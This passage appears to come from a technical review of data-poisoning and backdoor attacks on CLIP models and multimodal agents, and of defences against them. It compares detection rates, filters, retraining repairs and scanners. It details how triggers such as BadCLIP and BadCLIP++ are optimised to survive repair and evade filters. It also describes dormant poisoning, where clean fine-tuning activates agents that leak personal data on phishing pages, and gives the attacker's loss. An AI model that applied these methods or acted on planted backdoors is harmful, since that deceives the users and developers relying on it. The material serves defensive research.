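Suppose the top 5% of pairs have an average count of 3.2 and the rest average 0.36. The contrast is 2.84, and the value is 0.042. If widening the cut to 10% lowers the contrast to 2.22, the value falls to 0.022, so TraceGuard selects the smaller set.

It then tries to improve this set. If many of the selected pairs share a phrase that is rare elsewhere, it considers every pair with that phrase, including those below the cut. It can also narrow the set to a few pairs whose feature values are much higher than the rest. In a test on MP-Nav, an attack that links similar concepts, these steps raised the share of poison caught from 5% to 100% and lowered the share of clean data lost from 20% to 4%.

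Li and colleagues compared four filters on 19 attack set-ups. The table shows the share of poison each filter caught, with the average loss of clean data in the last row.

| Attack | CLIP similarity | VDC | Local density | TraceGuard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patch | 97.4% | 98.4% | 4.8% | 100.0% |
| Targeted poisoning | 100.0% | 32.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| ToxicTextCLIP | 93.7% | 93.8% | 0.0% | 91.3% |
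| BadCLIP++ | 26.3% | 89.7% | 6.3% | 100.0% |
| Shadowcast | 0.0% | 14.0% | 50.0% | 100.0% |
| CBV | 7.6% | 8.0% | 12.8% | 90.0% |
| Average of all 19 | 36.5% | 46.9% | 7.4% | 98.4% |
| Clean data lost, average | 4.6% | 23.0% | 3.8% | 5.4% |

The local-density results are very different from those Huang and colleagues reported. Dataset size may be the reason. Li and colleagues ran most of the contrastive attacks on 100,000 pairs, and a CLIP model trained on so few may not produce good enough vectors for the poison to stand out. Neither group tested this explanation, so these figures alone are not enough reason to dismiss the density detector.

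In 13 of the 19 set-ups, the attack succeeded at most 1% of the time after TraceGuard had filtered the data. TraceGuard failed most clearly against ToxicTextCLIP, which still succeeded 94% of the time after TraceGuard had caught 91% of its poison. When Li and colleagues removed every poisoned pair in a separate run, success fell to under 2%, so the few pairs TraceGuard missed had been enough for the attack to work. The CBV result is little evidence of whether TraceGuard works, because Li and colleagues' version of that attack succeeded only 4% of the time before any filtering, compared with at least 84% in the original paper.

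### When the attacker knows the filter

Li and colleagues also gave the attacker full knowledge of TraceGuard. The attacker could reword the poisoned captions so that they shared fewer phrases, and alter the pictures so that their neighbours looked more consistent. The second attack in the table, Text-Guided Backdoor, uses an ordinary word as its trigger in an image search system.

| Attack | Poison caught | Success without the filter | Success with the filter |
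| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BadCLIP++, original | 100% | 87.4% | 4.2% |
| BadCLIP++, four wordings | 100% | 87.3% | 9.0% |
| BadCLIP++, four wordings and altered pictures | 1% | 8.1% | 10.2% |
| Text-Guided Backdoor, original | 100% | 26.5% | 1.6% |
| Text-Guided Backdoor, two wordings | 12.7% | 33.9% | 16.5% |

As the theory predicts, BadCLIP++'s poison could escape the filter only after changes that ruined the attack. Text-Guided Backdoor is a counterexample, because simply using two wordings hid most of its poison without clearly weakening the attack. Its results varied a lot between training runs, so the exact success rates are uncertain, but the drop in detection is large.

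TraceGuard can also fail when nobody is trying to evade it. It caught all the BadCLIP++ poison in the main test, which used the original attack's poisoning rate of about 0.3%. But when Li and colleagues rebuilt the dataset with different amounts of poison, TraceGuard caught none of it at the four rates they tried below 5%. Replacing the filter's CLIP encoder with a closely related one cut the share of poison caught from 100% to 1%. A developer can't check for these failures without already knowing which pairs are poisoned.

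The amount of data TraceGuard removes does not show whether a dataset was poisoned. It discarded 5% to 10% of the pairs in clean datasets from a single source and 20% of those in a clean mixture of sources. In the mixture, it removed 41% of the pairs from Conceptual Captions but only 6% of those from one part of COCO, so filtering could noticeably change what a model learns about.

The filter took three to four hours on the largest dataset tested, which had nearly 600,000 examples. Its running time grew roughly in proportion to the size of the dataset, but nobody has tried it on hundreds of millions of pairs.

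### Watching the loss during training

Anti-Backdoor Learning, a method for ordinary classifiers, flags examples whose loss is unusually low early in training, assuming that models learn a backdoor quickly. Huang and colleagues found that it works poorly on CLIP. With the patch attack and a ResNet-50 encoder, it ranked a poisoned pair as more suspicious than a clean one only 28% of the time, which is worse than guessing. It was close to chance on most other attacks. They point out that a pair's loss in contrastive training depends partly on which other pairs are in the batch.

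The 28% is consistent with Yang and colleagues' observation that models learn poisoned pairs slowly early in training. Their training method, RoCLIP, uses this delay to keep the model from learning the false association, without having to identify the poisoned pairs.

### Training that resists poison

RoCLIP keeps a large pool of caption vectors from recent batches. In some passes through the data, it trains each picture to match the most similar caption in the pool instead of its own. It will probably match a clean photograph of a dog with another caption about a dog. It will probably do the same for a photograph of a dog with a false caption about basketball, as long as the model hasn't yet learned the false link. The remaining passes use the ordinary pairs, because the most similar caption in the pool is often a poor match, especially early in training.

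Yang and colleagues report that RoCLIP cut the success rate of targeted poisoning from 93.75% to 12.5% and the success rate of backdoor attacks to 0%, with similar zero-shot accuracy. They had to use the pool more often to defend against poisoning rates of up to 1%, and this lowered performance on some tasks.

SafeCLIP, a later method from the same group, first trains the model mostly on pictures and captions separately. It then divides the pairs into safe and risky groups by how well picture and caption match, and treats the groups differently so that the model is less likely to learn a false association from the risky pairs. In Huang and colleagues' tests with ResNet-50, SafeCLIP ranked a poisoned pair as riskier than a clean one only 46% to 86% of the time, depending on the attack.

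The same researchers compared both methods with ordinary training on data from which their density filter had removed 10%. The table shows attack success rates, with zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet in the last row.

| Attack | No defence | RoCLIP | SafeCLIP | Density filter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patch | 100.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Patch, captions already name the target | 95.0% | 0.0% | 19.9% | 0.0% |
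| Photo filter as trigger | 78.7% | 14.6% | 54.5% | 9.6% |
| Faint cartoon over the whole picture | 75.9% | 51.4% | 53.6% | 0.6% |
| Three triggers with several targets | 74.7% | 13.9% | 30.9% | 15.0% |
| Targeted poisoning | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| Accuracy on clean pictures | 16.2% to 17.1% | 12.2% to 15.2% | 16.7% to 17.6% | 15.8% to 16.7% |

Huang and colleagues found that RoCLIP reduced the model's accuracy by about a quarter in backdoor tests and did nothing to stop targeted poisoning. Both findings contradict the results of its developers, Yang and colleagues. The amount of poison may explain why the results on targeted poisoning differ. At a rate of 0.01%, Huang and colleagues' dataset contained about 230 copies of the target picture, while one of Yang and colleagues' examples used 15. SafeCLIP preserved the model's accuracy but was weak against triggers that cover the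 whole picture.

Some of SafeCLIP's accuracy probably comes from its extra training within each modality, which is known to improve CLIP models. When Huang and colleagues added similar training after filtering, accuracy rose to between 17.4% and 17.9%, and no attack succeeded more than 0.3% of the time. However, they developed the filter themselves, and the attackers in their comparison did not try to avoid detection.

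On Li and colleagues' smaller datasets, TraceGuard had no effect on ToxicTextCLIP's success rate. RoCLIP lowered it by 93 percentage points but also lowered clean performance by 18 points. Filtering the data first and then training with RoCLIP might stop attacks that survive either method alone, though the model would probably still lose accuracy.

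## Can a backdoor be detected or removed after training?

Someone who downloads a trained model usually can't filter its training data. They can train it further on clean data, search its weights for signs of a backdoor, or check inputs as they arrive. Attackers have adapted to each of these defences, most clearly in a series of attacks on CLIP.

### Retraining each modality separately

Bansal, Singhi and colleagues (2023) found in *CleanCLIP* that continuing ordinary training on clean image-text pairs does little to remove a backdoor. They trained CLIP on the 3 million pairs of Conceptual Captions, including 1,500 poisoned pairs meant to make it label pictures containing the trigger "banana". After ten passes through 100,000 clean pairs, a patch backdoor still succeeded 99.8% of the time.

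Because the clean pairs don't contain the trigger, the model can match their pictures to the right captions and still match any patched picture with bananas.

CleanCLIP adds a second loss that compares pictures only with pictures and captions only with captions. For a batch of $N$ pictures, the image part is

$$-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(u_i\cdot\tilde u_i/\tau)}{\sum_{k}\exp(u_i\cdot\tilde u_k/\tau)}$$

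where $u_i$ is the vector of picture $i$ and $\tilde u_i$ is the vector of an altered copy, for example with different colours. The text part does the same with reworded captions. To lower this loss, the image encoder must recognise a picture from its altered copy without help from any caption, so it has to rely on what the two copies share.

Bansal and colleagues compared photographs with copies carrying a faint overlay as the trigger. The average similarity between the encoder's representations of the two was about 0.80 in a clean model but only 0.19 in the poisoned model, because the overlay outweighed everything else in the picture. Retraining the poisoned model with CleanCLIP raised the similarity to about 0.72. The retraining data contained no triggers, so the increase was probably a side effect of teaching the encoder to ignore small alterations in general.

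The table shows attack success rates for four backdoors, with accuracy on ImageNet in the last row.

| Attack | Before repair | Ordinary loss only | Within-modality loss only | Both (CleanCLIP) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patch | 99.9% | 99.8% | 0.9% | 10.5% |
| Faint overlay | 99.5% | 99.0% | 0.5% | 9.8% |
| Slight warping of the picture | 99.2% | 98.0% | 0.02% | 0.1% |
| Patch, captions already name the target | 83.6% | 70.1% | 0.9% | 11.1% |
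| Accuracy on clean pictures | 18.3% to 19.3% | 17.8% to 18.5% | 11.1% to 13.4% | 18.1% to 19.0% |

The within-modality loss alone removes the backdoors almost completely, but the model also loses some of the genuine links between pictures and captions. The ordinary loss preserves those links, so CleanCLIP combines the two losses. When Bansal and colleagues used the combination during pretraining on the poisoned data, it failed against three of the four attacks, presumably because the model kept learning the false link from the poisoned pairs.

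CleanCLIP also weakened a patch backdoor planted in a stronger model, OpenAI's CLIP. Using 250,000 clean pairs, it reduced the backdoor's success rate from 94.6% to 17%, while the model's accuracy fell from 58.4% to 57%. A 17% success rate is still useful to an attacker who can try more than once.

### How much clean data the repair needs

The patch backdoor still worked 53% of the time after CleanCLIP was applied with 10,000 clean pairs, and 50% of the time with 50,000. With 10,000 pairs, the overlay and warping backdoors worked only 5.9% and 0.2% of the time. Backdoors that use a visible patch may therefore be harder to remove than those that use changes people overlook.

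The backdoor's success rate also depends on the source of the clean data. When Bansal and colleagues used 100,000 pairs from COCO, the patch backdoor succeeded 29% of the time and the overlay never did. With pairs from SBU Captions, another web collection, the patch succeeded 2.5% of the time and the overlay 20%. A user who doesn't know the trigger can't tell which dataset would work better. Accuracy also fell from about 19% to 15% with either dataset. That is a loss of about a fifth, though Bansal and colleagues call it minor.

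The repair was easier when the original data contained less poison. With 75 poisoned pairs in 3 million, the backdoor succeeded 95% of the time before repair and 2.4% afterwards. The 95% is much higher than Carlini and Terzis's results would suggest, possibly because Bansal and colleagues trained for about twice as many passes over the data and used the same kind of wording in their false captions as in the test, such as "a photo of a banana".

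A user who needs only a fixed set of labels can do better by training the image encoder on labelled pictures. When Bansal and colleagues did this with 50,000 ImageNet pictures, 50 for each class, no backdoor succeeded more than 0.2% of the time, and accuracy rose to about 41%. But this turns CLIP into an ordinary classifier for those labels, so it is no use for searching pictures with free text.

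### Triggers that resemble the target

Retraining removes a backdoor only if the clean data contradict it, and the BadCLIP attack (2024) exploits this. If a backdoor links a plain checkerboard patch to bananas, retraining can break the link without affecting how the model handles real bananas, because the two are unrelated. Liang and colleagues instead computed a patch that a clean CLIP model already represents as somewhat like a banana, so clean photographs of bananas help to keep the backdoor in place.

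The patch moves pictures towards captions about bananas, towards real photographs of bananas, and away from unaltered pictures of other things. Because the patch starts near its target, the model's weights need to change less during poisoning, which makes the backdoor harder to detect.

Liang and colleagues planted several backdoors in OpenAI's CLIP by fine-tuning it on 500,000 pairs, 1,500 of them poisoned, and then tried to repair it with 100,000 clean pairs.

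| Attack | Before repair | Ordinary clean fine-tuning | CleanCLIP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain patch | 96.3% | 64.5% | 17.1% |
| Faint overlay | 97.7% | 57.9% | 18.4% |
| Wave pattern | 80.4% | 30.9% | 21.7% |
| Adapted two-part trigger | 98.2% | 84.5% | 44.3% |
| BadCLIP | 98.8% | 92.5% | 89.6% |

Using clean pairs from SBU Captions instead made little difference, as BadCLIP still succeeded 87% of the time. The trigger survived CleanCLIP best when Liang and colleagues optimised it with both captions and pictures. A patch optimised only towards banana captions succeeded 74% of the time and one optimised only with pictures succeeded 65% of the time, but a patch optimised with both succeeded 88% of the time. Choosing which photographs to poison added another two percentage points.

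BadCLIP also worked on linear classifiers, where Carlini and Terzis's patch had failed in some cases. When Liang and colleagues trained a classifier on the poisoned encoder's vectors, BadCLIP succeeded 99% of the time, while the other backdoors they tested succeeded less than 0.2% of the time. This makes sense because a linear classifier learns from the vectors of real banana pictures, and BadCLIP puts patched pictures near those vectors.

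However, the main results don't show how often the same patch fools an unpoisoned CLIP. If it does so fairly often, part of the effect that survives CleanCLIP would come from the patch acting as an ordinary adversarial example, and retraining on clean pairs couldn't be expected to remove an effect that the poisoning didn't cause. That comparison would show how much of the 89.6% comes from the poison.

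Liang and colleagues assume the attacker controls the training, but BadCLIP uses CLIP's normal loss and changes only the data, so they argue it would also work for an attacker who can only poison the data. This is plausible when a developer fine-tunes a public CLIP model, because the attacker can download the same model to compute the patch. All their experiments start from such a model, so they don't show whether the attack works when someone trains CLIP from scratch on the poisoned pairs.

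### BadCLIP++ and the claim of persistence

A later defence, CleanerCLIP, trains on captions with small changes in meaning and reduced BadCLIP's success rate to 1.6%. That figure comes from the BadCLIP++ paper (Liang and colleagues, February 2026), which has the same first author as the BadCLIP paper and presents an attack designed to survive such repairs.

BadCLIP++ uses a trigger that looks like a small QR code. The attacker adds a phrase about bananas to each original caption instead of replacing the caption, so that the poisoned pairs look less suspicious. The original words still describe another subject, which weakens the poison, so the attacker picks captions that end up close to the target and optimises the trigger so that all triggered pictures have similar vectors, near the average for real bananas.

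An attacker who controls training can add two more terms to the loss. One pulls triggered pictures and their captions closer together, and the other penalises changes to weights that matter for normal tasks.

The researchers also offer a mathematical argument for persistence. Let $g_b$ be the gradient of the loss on triggered examples and $g_c$ the gradient of the loss on clean ones. After one retraining step of size $\eta$ on clean data, the change in the backdoor's loss satisfies

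$$\Delta\mathcal{L}_b \le -\eta\, g_b\cdot g_c+\tfrac{1}{2}\kappa\eta^2\lVert g_c\rVert^2$$

where $\kappa$ limits how sharply the loss curves. If the two gradients point in similar directions, their dot product is positive, and a small enough step can't increase the backdoor's loss. Liang and colleagues prove that the dot product isn't negative when triggered pictures lie close enough to real bananas and bananas lie far enough from everything else.

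The theorem's guarantee is much weaker than "persistence" suggests. It covers one small step of ordinary contrastive training, while a defender can take thousands of larger steps with a different loss. If the dot product is exactly zero, which the theorem allows, the bound doesn't rule out a small increase. The bound applies to the loss, not to the attack success rate.

The experiments say more about how the attack survives. The table shows its success rate as Liang and colleagues added parts of the method.

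| Version | Before repair | Ordinary clean fine-tuning | CleanCLIP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BadCLIP | 98.8% | 92.5% | 89.6% |
| BadCLIP with inserted phrases | 63.2% | 51.4% | 24.0% |
| BadCLIP++, poisoned data only | 98.9% | 93.4% | 81.1% |
| BadCLIP++ with both extra loss terms | 99.99% | 99.99% | 99.98% |

An attacker who can only supply data has a success rate of 81% after CleanCLIP, which is lower than the original BadCLIP's rate, although the captions are less conspicuous. The backdoor persists almost perfectly only when the attacker also controls the training. In all these tests, 0.3% of the fine-tuning data was poisoned, so they don't establish that backdoors persist at the much lower rates Carlini and Terzis studied.

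Liang and colleagues claim in their abstract that their backdoor has a success rate above 99.9% under nineteen defences, but their results contradict this. The rate was 96.3% after CleanerCLIP, 97.1% with RoCLIP and 0.4% with SafeCLIP. They dismiss SafeCLIP because the model's accuracy fell to 15%. But SafeCLIP also reduced accuracy from 60% to 21% when the data were clean, so much of the loss may come from how they retrained the model rather than from the poison.

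In a physical test, where cameras photographed printed triggers, BadCLIP++ also worked 65% of the time, while BadCLIP never did. A trigger computed from exact pixel values can easily stop working after printing, but black-and-white codes are more likely to keep working.

### Scanning an encoder for an unknown trigger

A user who suspects that an encoder has a backdoor but doesn't know the trigger can try to reconstruct one. DECREE (Feng et al., 2023) searches for the smallest pattern that makes the encoder give many different pictures nearly the same vector. A small pattern should be enough in an encoder with a backdoor, because the attacker has taught it to respond to the trigger this way. In a clean encoder, the pattern has to cover much more of the picture to have the same effect. The search needs the encoder's weights and some pictures, but no labels.

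DECREE computes a score by dividing the size of the reconstructed pattern by the largest size possible, and treats a score below 0.1 as a sign of a backdoor. OpenAI's clean CLIP scored 0.167, with a pattern size of about 25,205 out of a possible 150,528.

Liang and colleagues ran DECREE on backdoored encoders for the BadCLIP paper. Encoders with older backdoors scored between 0.017 and 0.054, low enough for the scanner to flag them all. The encoder with the BadCLIP backdoor scored 0.136 and was not flagged. Its weights had changed less, and the pattern DECREE reconstructed was spread over the whole picture, as it was for the clean encoder.

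The scanner did worse against the older backdoors in the BadCLIP++ experiments than in the earlier test. It flagged 100% of the encoders with an overlay backdoor and 80% of those with a plain patch, but only 20% of those with BadEncoder, which it had caught before. It flagged 30% of BadCLIP encoders, 10% of BadCLIP++ encoders and no clean ones. These rates are rough, since they are all multiples of 10%, which suggests about ten models per attack.

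Two other scanners, MM-BD and SEER, flagged BadCLIP++ 30% and 20% of the time, respectively. But each also flagged 10% of clean encoders, so an alarm from either would be weak evidence of a backdoor. A low DECREE score is a good reason to reject an encoder, but a normal score doesn't show that the encoder is clean.

### Correcting attention while the model runs

Retraining and scanning both happen before anyone uses the model. CleanSight, from *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models*, intervenes when a vision-language model processes a suspicious picture, without changing the model's weights.

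A language model divides its attention among the picture's vectors and the words so far to produce each word of its answer. The shares add up to 1, so if the part of the picture with the trigger takes an unusually large share, less remains for the question, and the planted response can override what the user asked. CleanSight looks for this shift in attention from text to image and removes the picture vectors that receive too much attention, so the model answers from the rest of the input.

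Removing the affected vectors suits a trigger that is a patch in one corner of a picture, because the user can do without that corner. It is less suited to a trigger spread over the whole picture, where it could also remove what the question is about. A text trigger would need a different correction, since it doesn't depend on the picture.

An attacker who knows about the defence might train the model to respond to a trigger without this shift in attention. An attacker who controls the training could penalise the shift directly, but one who can only supply data would have to find a trigger that doesn't cause it. The defence is therefore likely to be more reliable against poisoned data than against a model from a malicious supplier.

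Several defences for CLIP check inputs by testing how stable the model's output is. STRIP, for instance, disturbs the input and measures how uncertain the model becomes. A trigger tends to force the same answer even when the rest of the picture changes, so unusual certainty suggests that a trigger is present. In tests by Liang and colleagues, such methods detected patched and warped pictures well but performed close to chance on BadCLIP++.

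### Poison that fine-tuning activates

Lee, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Against Dormant Poisoning Attacks Across Language and Multimodal Agents*, describe a training-level attack in which clean fine-tuning activates the harmful behaviour. The released model appears safe until a user fine-tunes it on harmless examples of their own task, and no trigger in the input is needed. This contradicts the assumption behind CleanCLIP that further training on clean data can only help.

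Earlier work by Gloaguen and colleagues had shown this in text models. The attacker repeatedly simulates what a user might do, by fine-tuning a temporary copy on ordinary data. The attacker then adjusts the original weights $\theta$ to reduce

$$\lambda_1\mathcal{L}_{\text{safe}}(\theta)+\lambda_2\mathcal{L}_{\text{harm}}(\theta^{\text{ft}})+\lambda_3\mathcal{L}_{\text{harm}}(\theta+\epsilon)$$

where $\theta^{\text{ft}}$ are the copy's weights after fine-tuning and $\epsilon$ is random noise. The first term keeps the released model's behaviour safe. The second makes it harmful after fine-tuning, and the third helps this work when the user's data or settings differ from the simulation.

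Lee and colleagues extended the attack to multimodal agents, which look at a computer screen and choose what action to take next. An activated agent might, for example, enter the user's personal information on a phishing page instead of avoiding the page. The researchers planted three types of harmful behaviour in each of two models, then fine-tuned them for 100 steps on OS-Genesis, a dataset of ordinary computer tasks. The table shows how often the agents took harmful actions in situations left out of the poisoning data.

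| Type of risk | Qwen2.5-VL (3B), at release | After fine-tuning | Qwen3-VL (8B), at release | After fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Personal | 17.1% | 82.9% | 4.9% | 80.5% |
| Unknown | 0.0% | 90.5% | 2.4% | 83.3% |
| Phishing | 14.3% | 71.4% | 21.4% | 100.0% |
| Average | 10.5% | 81.6% | 9.6% | 87.9% |

With a batch size of 8, the fine-tuning used at most 800 different examples, so a user wouldn't need a large project to activate the poison. The behaviour also spread to types of risk that the attacker had not included, where harmful actions rose from 36% to 79% on the smaller model and from 7% to 41% on the larger one.

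The test set had only 97 examples, and the phishing percentages are consistent with a group of only 14, so the 100% figure is less certain than it looks. Fine-tuning without poison can also make a model less safe. In Lee and colleagues' test on a text model, harmful answers rose from 0.5% to 9.5% after fine-tuning without poison, and from 0% to 61.5% with it. The agent results would be stronger with the same control, though ordinary fine-tuning seems unlikely to explain such large increases.

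### Previewing each training step

LookAhead, a defence by Lee and colleagues, uses the fact that a dormant model must behave safely at release. Before fine-tuning, the user collects the model's responses to about 50 harmful requests. The model also writes a harmless version of each request, such as opening a program's official download page instead of installing the program from an untrusted link.

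Before each training step, LookAhead makes a temporary copy of the weights and applies approximately the change that the step would cause. It then checks whether the model's original response would become less likely for a harmful request or more likely for a harmless one. If so, it adds a penalty to the loss. The check on harmless requests is meant to keep the model from becoming overcautious.

| Model and method | Harmful actions, types of risk in the poison | Harmful actions, other types of risk | Average performance on normal tasks |
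| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-VL, ordinary fine-tuning | 81.6% | 79.0% | 70.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, LookAhead | 6.4% | 22.0% | 68.9% |
| Qwen3-VL, ordinary fine-tuning | 87.9% | 41.0% | 67.7% |
| Qwen3-VL, LookAhead | 0.0% | 0.0% | 67.9% |

An older defence called Lisa did nearly as well on Qwen3-VL when it used the same 50 examples. It held harmful actions to 1.6% and 0%, but performance on normal tasks fell to 64.5%. Much of the protection may therefore come from having suitable examples, and the preview may mainly reduce the loss of normal performance.

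Those examples are also the defence's weak point for multimodal agents. When Lee and colleagues replaced a quarter of them with harmful responses, the rate of harmful actions on Qwen2.5-VL rose from 6.4% to 20.8%. Replacing half raised it to 49.1%. Even in the original set, an AI judge rated only 78% of the responses safe. A poisoned model that already behaves badly in some situations at release could therefore lead the defence to preserve bad behaviour.

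The experiments cover models with up to 8 billion parameters. The harmful requests for the multimodal agents came from the same benchmark as the test, although from different categories. An attacker who designed the poison to get past LookAhead might do better.

### With few clean data, or without the weights

Someone who has the weights but little clean data is usually better off replacing a suspect model than repairing it. If the encoder is supposed to be OpenAI's CLIP, for example, they can download the original for free and check its checksum in seconds. Repair makes more sense when the model has been through expensive training that the user can't repeat.

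In that case, 10,000 clean pairs are enough for CleanCLIP to weaken some backdoors, but a patch trigger may still work half the time. Bansal and colleagues found that giving the within-modality loss more weight strengthened the repair against an overlay backdoor with little effect on accuracy, so that is worth trying before collecting more data. CleanCLIP is not a reliable defence against BadCLIP, and the repair may not carry over to other components, since clean fine-tuning did little to remove the backdoor from a poisoned connector. Fine-tuning can also activate dormant poison even when the new data are clean, so the user should repeat any safety tests afterwards, even if the model passed them before.

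A user who reaches the model only through an online service can't retrain it, run DECREE or correct its attention. They can still submit slightly altered copies of an important picture and see whether an implausible answer stays the same. They can also ask an unrelated model the same question, which is a useful check if the two models don't share an encoder. Neither check would reliably catch an attack like BadCLIP++, so if an agent can spend money or enter passwords, requiring a person's approval for those actions is safer than relying on detecting the trigger.
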